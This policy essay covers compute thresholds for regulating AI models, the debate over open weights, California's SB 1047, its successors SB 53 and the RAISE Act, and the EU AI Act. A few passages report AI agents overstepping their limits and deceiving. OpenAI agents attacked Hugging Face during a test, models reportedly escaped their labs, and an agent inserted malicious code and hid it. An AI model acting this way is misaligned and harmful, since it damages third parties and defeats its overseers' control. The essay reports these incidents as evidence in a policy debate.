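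Meta trained each version of Llama 2, the open-weight model it released in July 2023, on 2 trillion tokens. The smallest version has 7 billion parameters, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The same calculation works for other open models.

| Open-weight model | Released | Parameters in use | Tokens | Training FLOP | Highest line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
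| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | None |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 13 billion | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |

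A training compute threshold of 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) would have covered the two larger versions of Llama 2 but not the smallest. Training Llama 3.1 405B took far more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but only 38% of the 10²⁶ in Biden's executive order. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its training compute was a third of the EU's threshold.

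According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²³ operations therefore takes about 530 chips running for a week. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that costs about $180,000, or somewhat more in practice because real training runs never reach full speed. At the same price, 10²⁶ operations cost about $180 million. Lowering a rule's threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²³ can therefore extend it from a handful of rich companies to university departments.

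### What each proposal would have required

A critic published the best-known list of these proposals in January 2024 to show that safety groups had sought to ban open models already in use. The list is useful, but it mixes bans with other requirements and sometimes treats an example as a demand. The table makes these distinctions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and the largest Llama 2 model scored about 69% on it.

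| Date | Proposal | Sponsor | Where duties would begin | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Filing to the Commerce Department | CAIS | For example, 10²³ FLOP, 80 billion parameters or 70% on MMLU | Safety requirements that the critic considers a ban in effect |
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | 24 researchers at companies, universities and think tanks | For example, 10²⁶ | Safety standards, possibly with a licence |
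| September 2023 | Framework for a US AI act | Senators Blumenthal and Hawley | No number, but GPT-4 as an example | Licence |
| 2023 | Plan for tiers of general-purpose AI | The Future Society, a think tank | 10²³ or 68% on MMLU | Ability to withdraw a released model |
| October 2023 | Executive order | President Biden | 10²⁶ | Reporting |
| March 2024 | *Defense in Depth* | Gladstone AI, for the State Department | For example, tiers at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ | Lighter duties, then a licence, then a ban |
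| April 2024 | Model bill | CAIP | 10²⁴ | Registration and testing, then permits for riskier models |

Of these proposals, only The Future Society's would clearly have banned publishing the weights of the models it covered, because it required developers to be able to withdraw a model and published weights cannot be recalled. CAIS's wording was looser. In the passage the critic quotes, CAIS gives 10²³ as an example of a threshold and promises to update it. The critic infers, reasonably, that open developers could not have met the attached duties. The critic also writes as if the threshold covered all of Llama 2, but the smallest version would have fallen below it.

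The two proposals with the most official weight would not have banned any open model of the time. Biden's executive order, as Heim and Koessler summarise it, required companies above its compute threshold to notify the government of training runs, report how they protected the weights and share the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report quarterly, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to write the reporting requirement into law. Trump revoked the order four months later. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework was a one-page outline by two senators, and its proposed licence for models like GPT-4 would not have covered Llama 2.

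The Gladstone plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), sounded more official than it was. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* correctly described it as government-commissioned, but the plan carries a disclaimer that its views are not the government's. It proposed an agency with the power to license AI development, backed by civil and criminal liability. For the time being, nobody would be allowed to develop models in the top tier, which began at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and would have included GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

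Mowshowitz supported the general design but objected to these numbers in *On the Gladstone Report*. He thought 10²⁷ was the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban. Gladstone's side replied that every number was an illustration, not a recommendation. The plan's executive summary supports this, since it describes an "example regulatory regime" and leaves regulators to choose their own thresholds. Mowshowitz answered, correctly, that people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He also noted that Gladstone had no EA funding or ties, so its numbers are poor evidence of what the EA-funded groups wanted.

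The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) proposed a bill that was closer to the Gladstone plan. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) states that the bill corresponds to one part of that plan, and both would have created a Frontier AI Systems Administration. According to Mowshowitz's *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, developers using less than 10²⁴ FLOP would have had no duties. Developers above that threshold would have had to register their training plans and test the model every month. If the model reached 80% on certain benchmarks, they would have had to stop and apply for separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment.

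CAIP's bill exempted existing systems and told officials to weigh the benefits of open source before deciding. But Mowshowitz, who agreed with most of the bill, found that an open-weight model would fail five of its eight criteria for a deployment permit. For example, the developer could not trace who used the model or shut it down. He concluded that the bill's logic made such models illegal above the permit threshold, and that the clause about weighing benefits only let the drafters avoid admitting it. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B three months later, and under the bill it would very probably have needed permits it could not get.

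The bill's penalties and emergency powers were also easy for opponents to attack. Anyone who knowingly trained a model after the agency refused a permit would face 10 to 25 years in prison, and the president could seize model weights in an emergency. Will Duffield of the libertarian Cato Institute called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

### Howard's case for open models

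Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free machine-learning course fast.ai, set out the open-source objection at length in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He published it in July 2023 in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had appeared that month. He argued that licensing would be most dangerous if AI became as powerful as the advocates of licensing feared.

He wrote that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that a buyer won't misuse it. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore make companies keep the model to themselves and sell access through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still study the full model, retrain it and use it to build a better one, but customers can't. If AI becomes enormously powerful, this difference could leave a few companies stronger than any state.

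Howard also doubted that the restrictions would hold. He argued that weights are only numbers, so spies and thieves can copy them, and that ambitious people can take jobs at the companies or the licensing agency. Gamers around the world also own many suitable chips and could train a model together over the internet, and preventing that would require surveillance of personal computers. He preferred rules on risky uses of AI, with checks before anyone connects it to sensitive infrastructure, and he expected defenders with good models to outnumber attackers.

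*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from Howard's company Answer.AI, turned this into advice for legislators. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish the weights of their main models, so a law on release would fall almost entirely on open developers. The essay proposed regulating deployment instead, meaning any use of a model in a product or inside a company. This would be fairer, but once the weights are public, a criminal can deploy the model without telling anyone, and the authorities can only punish him afterwards, if they find him.

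*Frontier AI Regulation* had acknowledged each of Howard's main points on a single page near its end, according to a later reply by one of its lead authors. He conceded that the paper should have said more about concentrated power, which several of its authors had published on before. But he didn't think a gentler paper would have won Howard over, because Howard found the idea of licensing AI development abhorrent in itself. At a public discussion that month, the authors asked Howard whether he would still publish a system that turned out to be more like an atom bomb than like the vote, and by this account he answered that AI is not like an atom bomb.

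Howard's answer leaves out the case that worried the authors, in which one attacker can do damage that a million defenders cannot undo. His reasoning works less well there than for harms that many defenders can fix, such as software flaws. The authors' reply also has a gap. It briefly acknowledges the risk of concentrated power, but that doesn't reduce the risk and does little to answer the claim that the whole scheme would entrench a few companies.

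Low thresholds were not the only cause of this opposition. The paper's example threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about five times GPT-4's training compute and far above that of any open model, yet Howard objected as strongly as anyone. SB 1047 later used the same threshold, and open-source developers fought the bill too.

### Whether compute measures danger

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, objected to compute thresholds on technical grounds. She did not oppose regulation, and had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to be much use.

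One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023 that the smallest Llama 3 outperformed a year later. By the usual formula, training Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the small Llama took 7.2 × 10²³, about a fifth as much. CAIP's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered Falcon but not the small Llama. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, so a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP might perform like one trained with as much as 2 × 10²⁶.

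Heim and Koessler nevertheless defend thresholds. They accept that compute is an even cruder proxy for risk than for what a model can do. But they argue that compute can be known before training and that a cloud company can check it without seeing any secrets. It also tracks cost, so a threshold spares small developers. They therefore recommend using a compute threshold as a first filter to tell officials which models to examine. Tests should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. They think Hooker raised real difficulties but misdescribed how the American and European rules used thresholds.

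This is a good defence of Biden's order. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer fills in some forms and shares some test results. The same argument is a much weaker defence of the proposals with the lowest compute thresholds, which attached heavy duties directly to crossing them, so a false alarm could prevent a model's release altogether. A threshold also doesn't spare small developers if a training run costing a few hundred thousand dollars crosses it.

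Some of Hooker's points have grown stronger since. Heim and Koessler left later training out of the count partly because it usually added only about 1%, but companies now use far more compute for it. Newer models also improve their answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question, and a count of training operations omits that computation. DeepSeek's R1 frightened investors even though its base model was trained with a third of the compute in the EU's threshold. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on Gladstone had warned that a legal limit on compute would itself push researchers to get more out of fewer operations.

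### What people could have known in 2023

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to Llama 2 or to the thousands of modified versions of it. Some advocates had expected worse. Jeffrey Ladish, whose group demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers, called for the government to stop Llama 2's release. According to the critic's list, he thought it more likely to cause over a billion dollars of damage than under a million. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't prove that the precaution was foolish, because the advocates erred only if they had reason at the time to think that their threshold was too low.

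BLOOM, which was trained with almost four times the proposed limit of 10²³ FLOP, had been free to download since the summer of 2022 without any disaster. CAIS's filing was one of many in the NTIA consultation. Another, Foundation for American Innovation's *NTIA Comment on AI Accountability Policy*, recommended reserving licences and outside audits for the most powerful systems, "especially ones that are yet to be developed". The think tank did not oppose regulation, so its proposal was a realistic alternative.

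CAIP also heard the objection directly when it announced its plans on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI (Center for AI Policy, 2023). Its early definition of frontier AI included any model that scored above 70% on MMLU. A commenter pointed out that dozens of modified Llama 2 models already did so and were "laughably far from threats", and suggested defining the frontier as a percentage of the best model's performance, so that the threshold would rise as models improved. Another asked whether developers had vetted CAIP's claim that its proposals would not impede the vast majority of them. CAIP answered that it was confident of this, but that it would rethink the proposals or stop making the claim if feedback proved it wrong. By April 2024 it had raised the benchmark threshold to 80% and exempted existing systems, so the criticism may have had some effect.

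One serious argument for a low compute threshold was that a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year as methods improve, and legislators may never lower it once it is law. Another reader of Mowshowitz's post reasoned that a threshold meant to stop dangerous future models might have to exclude GPT-4 today. MIRI (2024) took a related position in its filing on open weights. It thought current systems probably posed no catastrophic risk, but wanted the government to set a precedent before more dangerous weights were released.

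These are reasons to let an agency lower its threshold, as CAIP's bill did, but they don't show that a release in 2023 needed to be illegal. A duty to test models above 10²³ would have prepared regulators for the same future while burdening open developers far less, and a lower threshold could have followed if the tests found something alarming. The limits of 10²³ that in effect barred publication were therefore too low, and people could see that at the time. This criticism applies to The Future Society and, less firmly, to CAIS, but not to the Biden order or *Frontier AI Regulation*.

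It is less clear how much harm the low thresholds did. None of them became law. Biden had asked the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, to study open models. NTIA's *Recommendations* took a middle course, advising the government to monitor these models and keep the option of restricting them later.

The damage was mostly to trust. When advocates assured people that nobody had proposed limits on existing models, a sceptic could quickly find documents that proposed them. One participant in these debates argues that hostility to open source was perhaps the main reason that a group of anonymous posters who wanted faster AI became a political force. Some of them flew flags showing a graphics chip and the words "come and take it". Another longtime member of the LessWrong community commented on CAIP's announcement that safety groups were playing down the costs of their proposals,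 and that the commenter no longer expected them to be honest. This critic had thought AI risk worth working on, so the advocates were losing sympathisers as well as provoking people like Howard.

### Open-weight models in 2026

The suspicion persisted into the summer of 2026, when Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other organisations signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, says nobody had admitted to leading the opposition, but some of the letter's supporters suspected AI safety advocates and effective altruists. Parts of the Trump administration also disliked open models, but because of China. Anthropic did not sign the letter, and said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities.

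The exception may soon matter more, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Such a model would be harder to manage than a closed one with the same abilities, as Leicht explains in *Locked Down*. The government accepted the release of Fable 5 after Anthropic showed it classifiers, which are separate programs that make the model refuse dangerous requests. But anyone who has an open model's weights can run it without classifiers. Leicht expects that no government will tolerate highly capable models that can be run this way. This supports the advocates' old point that nobody can recall published weights, but it doesn't justify the 10²³ threshold.

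Howard's side can point out that the worst incidents of the year came from closed models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a company test, in the same month that Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covered the open letter. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a case from the British AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and then hide this. A rule against publishing weights would not have prevented either incident. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June also supported part of Howard's warning, since one government order cut off every customer at once, whereas nobody can cut off a person who has a copy of Llama.

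But the attack on Hugging Face is also a problem for Howard's 2023 argument that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. OpenAI's agents did their damage during testing, before any release. The later Answer.AI essay holds up better, because it counts use inside a company as deployment and would regulate it.

Tech Policy Press wants the government's risk reviews to include open models, and names Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as one that needs attention. An American licensing requirement could not have stopped Moonshot from training the model or putting its weights online. The Gladstone plan proposed an international agency and treaties to deal with foreign developers, but only in its last stage, after domestic licensing was in place.

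## California's SB 1047 and the narrower laws that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Its duties would begin at 10²⁶ operations, a threshold far above the ones that had angered open-source developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) estimated that this was roughly ten times the compute used for any model of the time. The bill still became the advocates' best-known defeat. Critics treat it as the standard example of overreach, while supporters think it proved that opponents will fight a mild bill as hard as a harsh one. The two sides often have different versions in mind, because Wiener rewrote much of the text before the legislature passed it in August.

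### The text in April and in August

Three groups sponsored the bill: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety; Encode Justice, founded by teenagers to give young people a say on AI; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group. The progressives wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. Astral Codex Ten, whose account of the campaign relies on anonymous supporters, reports that someone apparently made a deal to combine the progressives' demands with those of the safety advocates.

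Most of the duties concerned "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that an AI system committed largely on its own. The table compares the 8 April text, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), with the text that passed, its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model.

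| Provision | April 2024 | As passed | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model from 2024 | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute | By June |
| Before training | Certify that the model can't have a hazardous capability, or adopt a safety protocol | Adopt a safety protocol | June |
| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | August |
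| Shutdown capability | All copies in the custody or control of "a person" | Only copies the developer controls | June |
| Outside audits | As appropriate | Yearly from 2026 | June and later |
| Modified models | Original developer responsible, with no upper limit | Responsibility passes to anyone who spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million on fine-tuning | By June, dollar floor in August |
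| Whistleblowers | May report violations | May also report dangerous models of any size | After June |
| Customer checks by large computing clusters | Yes | Yes | Hardly at all |
| State agency | Frontier Model Division | Nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with an existing agency writing the rules | August |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Up to 10% of compute cost, then 30%, and only after harm or imminent risk | August |
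| Perjury penalty | Yes | No | August |
| Uniform public price lists | Yes | No | August |

The final text would have required a developer to secure a model against theft before training it, and to publish a protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. After training, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, add safeguards, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. It would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. For a model that cost $100 million in compute, the largest civil penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

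The August amendments weakened parts of the bill but tightened others. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* notes that developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, and that auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important would face penalties. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* exaggerated one of the concessions, reporting that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a catastrophe had happened. In fact, the final text also allowed penalties for violations that posed an imminent risk to public safety or caused injuries or property damage far short of a catastrophe.

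The $100 million floor protected small developers, but it would have weakened the law over time. At the chip prices used earlier, 10²⁶ operations cost about $180 million, so after a 44% fall in prices the law would not have covered a model trained with that many operations, however capable it was. Starting in 2027, state officials could have changed the operations threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the dollar floor.

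### The charge of breadth

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, criticized the bill the week it was introduced and again after Newsom vetoed it. In *What Comes After SB 1047?* he called it sweeping, though its supporters often described it as "light touch". The bill would have set liability rules for large models, required data centers to check their customers, created an auditing industry and a regulator to oversee it, protected whistleblowers, and started a public computing project. Ball thought that only the liability rules had received much public debate, and that Newsom was wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew".

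Ball and the sponsors were both right, because they were describing different things. The sponsors meant that the bill would affect few companies. Nobody had yet trained a model large enough for it to cover, and its customer checks applied only to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips and could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Ball meant that the bill would create many new institutions and duties at once.

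His complaint about the lack of debate is partly fair. The Assembly committee's long analysis lists the customer checks, which would have required data centers to collect payment details and internet addresses and keep records for seven years, but it never discusses whether the checks are a good idea. The committee did examine the audits, the shutdown rule and the new agency. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) reports that critics also argued the audits would tie liability to best practices that didn't yet exist.

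Kohler and Klaus, of the Carnegie Endowment, attribute much of the hostility to the bill's first version, and think its perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language helped draw the criticism. The price lists were even more clearly unnecessary, since requiring AI companies to charge every customer the same price has little to do with preventing a pandemic. By contrast, developers already had to meet the "reasonable care" standard under ordinary negligence law.

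### False claims and sound objections

Opponents warned that the bill could send founders to jail. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* claimed that developers could face perjury charges for failing to imagine every possible misuse of their model. But perjury requires knowingly swearing to something false, so failing to foresee a misuse would not qualify. The April text treated a good-faith mistake as compliance if the developer reported it within 30 days of completing training and stopped operating the model until the developer had met the other duties. The warning had some basis in the early bill, which extended the crime of perjury to the new certificates. It had almost none after August, although existing law against filing false documents with a state agency still applied.

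SB 1047 originally let developers claim an exemption by guaranteeing, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability. Ball (2024), in *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*, described this optional guarantee as the bill's basic mechanism. A developer who couldn't give it could still train the model under a safety protocol, so the California Chamber of Commerce was wrong to call the rule a catch-22 that would stop companies from training frontier models altogether. The Chamber was right, though, that developers can't reliably judge a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed and removed the exemption in June.

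According to a critic quoted by Astral Codex Ten, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that SB 1047's "kill switch" would effectively destroy the open-source community. The critic complains that nobody mentioned Li's billion-dollar start-up, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Her financial interest is relevant, but it doesn't show that her argument was wrong.

The bill's wording is better evidence. In April, its shutdown requirement covered all copies of a model on machines belonging to "a person" without making clear which person, so open-source developers had reason to worry. From June, it covered only copies the developer controlled, so anyone who had downloaded an open-weight model could have kept using it. Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress were therefore relying on an outdated objection when they cited Li's article that summer. NetChoice, a technology trade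 group, claimed that competitors could use kill switches to shut down each other's work, but neither version allowed this.

Ball had gone further in February, writing in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". That was false of nearly every open model, since they were too small for the bill to cover. His claim had some merit for the largest future models, because SB 1047 made a company that published a model's weights partly responsible for keeping other people's modified copies safe.

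The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across the full range of fine-tuning it would have been responsible for. OpenAI said its models began to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 learned from about 65 million times as many, or 13 trillion, according to a leaked and uncertain account. Yet the original developer would have stayed responsible until somebody else had used 3 × 10²⁵ operations on fine-tuning, or 30% of the threshold for a new model.

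The change to "reasonable care" helped, because developers no longer had to guarantee anything. *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), a defence of Andreessen Horowitz's position, complained that developers would be liable for what others did with their models. The final text partly answers this by excluding harms that a model had not materially enabled. But the final wording was muddled and, read literally, said the opposite of what the drafters presumably meant. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative of the original only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would leave out the cheap changes that worried the committee.

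Supporters also made doubtful claims. The committee said the bill did not create a licensing regime. But from 2028, the version it was proposing would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model, which is fairly close to a licence. The final bill kept the audits and dropped the certificate.

### How the bill failed

The Senate passed an early version in May by 32 votes to 1. In late August the Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 to 15, and the Senate approved the final text by 29 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the amendments made the bill milder. Supporters had a two-thirds majority in the Senate, enough to override a veto there, but were five votes short of one in the Assembly.

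OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which makes it hard to believe that the big companies designed it to crush their competitors. OpenAI argued that Congress should make such rules, not a state. Musk's xAI supported the bill, and Anthropic gave it cautious support after Wiener accepted some of its suggestions. Fortune (2024) lists Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, among the opponents. According to KQED, several California Democrats in Congress also asked Newsom to veto the bill. Because fellow Democrats opposed it, Newsom could veto it without seeming to side with Republicans.

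Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll that supporters and opponents had worded together, according to Astral Codex Ten. Its sources blame the veto on wealthy investors close to Newsom, particularly Ron Conway, a major donor who apparently lobbied against the bill. Their explanation is plausible, but they were on the losing side and are guessing about a private decision.

Newsom objected in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He didn't mention perjury, customer checks or open-source software. He agreed with Wiener that California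 shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

This doesn't fit well with the charge that advocates had asked for too much. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that Newsom found the bill both too narrow and too sweeping. The two complaints are compatible if he wanted to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, terrorists who adapted an open model to design a weapon would ignore a rule for users. Newsom also misdescribed the bill when he complained that it regulated basic functions. Its duties applied to large models that might cause a catastrophe, whatever else people used them for.

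Hardly anyone on either side had asked Newsom for a law that covered smaller models, and opponents had spent months demanding guarantees that small developers would be exempt. Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, suspects that Newsom's reasons were political messaging but doubts they can be dismissed entirely, since something must have persuaded him that criticising compute thresholds was good politics. A year later, however, Newsom signed a law with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the size of the models covered probably did not decide the veto.

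### What passed afterwards

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on AI rules, listing Li first. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and outside checks on companies' claims. It favored regulation more than Astral Codex Ten's sources had expected from a group that included Li. Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, along those lines, and Newsom signed it that September.

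New York's legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
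|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue above $500 million | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No |
| Customer checks | Yes | No | No |
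| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fines | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services |

Illinois's SB 315 later brought back audits, but in the weak form that Bullock criticises.

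These laws suggest that the drafting mattered. Two Democratic governors refused to accept the stronger duties and then signed laws without them. KQED's headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, gives this explanation. The day after the veto, Ball had written that he thought the safety community could get a sensible result by taking up audits, whistleblower protection or transparency one at a time. SB 53 didn't quite follow this advice, because it combined transparency, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Combining several policies was therefore not enough to prevent a bill from becoming law, and SB 53 was more likely acceptable because each policy required little of the companies.

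But SB 53 might not exist without SB 1047. Newsom had promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on a better approach, and the expert group gave Wiener recommendations that the governor could hardly disown. Some of SB 1047's supporters had warned that it was the best deal the industry would ever get, and Rob Wiblin asked whether people worried about extinction should join unions and AI ethics campaigners behind a much broader bill. Ball urged them not to, and the next bill in California was instead milder. SB 1047's larger demands may have made SB 53 look reasonable, but nobody can check this, because no legislator tried a bill like SB 53 in 2024.

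Companies had also changed their positions. In September 2025, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, according to KQED. By then the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so a law requiring them to publish one added little to what they were already doing. The change in positions was partly a response to the milder bill, so it isn't a wholly separate explanation. A company could have opposed third-party audits in 2024 and accepted a transparency rule in 2025 without changing its views on either.

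The omissions could matter. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test. SB 1047's ban on using dangerous models would probably not have stopped the test, because it made an exception for "reasonable evaluation". But the bill would already have required an audit of OpenAI's controls, and the company would have needed a tested way to shut the agents down, or at least a written plan for one.

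### Whether the sponsors should have asked for less

Suppose, using invented numbers, that SB 1047 was worth 100 and a law like SB 53 was worth 50 and certain to pass in 2024. If a veto would have left the advocates with nothing, they should have chosen SB 1047 only if its chance of becoming law was above 50%. In fact, SB 53 became law a year after the veto. If the delay reduced its value to 45, SB 1047 was the better choice at any chance above about 9%, since 100 × 0.09 + 45 × 0.91 is roughly 50.

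The sponsors couldn't have counted on a second attempt, so the fairer figure for 2024 is between 9% and 50%. They had won large majorities and had a favourable poll, but Newsom had given them no commitment and was courting the industry. Reasonable people could have put the odds above or below that figure. The delay also did less harm than it seems, because SB 1047's audits and penalties would not have begun until January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect.

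This calculation leaves out any harm the fight did to later efforts. Leicht expected the veto to reassure governments that wanted to leave AI alone, discredit compute thresholds and harden opposition everywhere. He also saw a risk in calling the bill minimal, because if even a minimal safety bill could fail in California, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety rules was weak. California and New York both kept compute thresholds, but opposition did harden. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told a Lawfare podcast that SB 1047 had become a litmus test for membership of the AI safety community, and the industry later made Bores its main electoral target. Leicht still declined to call the strategy a mistake, because a campaign can fail without having been wrong from the start.

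The first draft of SB 1047 is harder to defend than the bill that reached Newsom. Its perjury penalty, price lists and predictions about untrained models added little safety, and critics kept using them against the bill after Wiener had removed them. A milder first draft might not have won over OpenAI, Google or Meta, which all opposed the August version too, but the sponsors would have given up nothing they wanted to keep. Ball had publicly attacked the perjury penalty by April, yet it stayed in the bill until August.

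## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for regulating AI models instead of their risky uses. France, Germany and Italy had raised the same objection to the EU's AI Act ten months earlier, and largely lost. The Act now places duties directly on the developers of general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which for a large company is far more than the American state laws allow.

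Some critics think this victory did too much political damage. Leicht wrote in late 2024 that the Act had used up a lot of political goodwill and remained very unpopular in the member states that matter most for AI. Gabriele Mazzini, the main drafter of the European Commission's original proposal, blames haste and alarm. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports an interview in which he said that ChatGPT had created "enormous time pressure" and fuelled "apocalyptic scenarios". According to the article, lawmakers then added a section on models to a nearly finished law. It mentions FLI's pause letter as part of the alarm.

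### How early the safety groups began

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. As Aspen Digital describes it, the proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Because hiring counted as a high-risk use, the seller of a program that ranks job applicants would have had to manage its risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee it. But a model like GPT-3 has no single intended purpose, and its developer would have had few duties.

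Safety groups noticed this gap at once. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had commented on the Commission's plans before the proposal appeared, according to its *EU AI Act* page. The *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), published that August, cited GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with violence as an example of what the draft might miss. Six days later, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, who study existential risk, sent in their own comments, titled *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation* (2021).

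In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of member states' governments, added an article on general-purpose systems that mostly spared their developers from duties. *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (Shrishak and Uuk, 2022), by researchers from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI, complained that the article failed to address the systems' harms. By then FLI's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022) put general-purpose systems first.

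In 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed stricter rules than those in the eventual law. Its paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* proposed that every developer of a general-purpose system assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and have an independent body check the system before it went on sale. The plan had no compute threshold, and the paper's examples included BERT, a small, free language model from 2018. It therefore had the same fault as the low thresholds that American groups proposed a year later, which was that it would cover small models.

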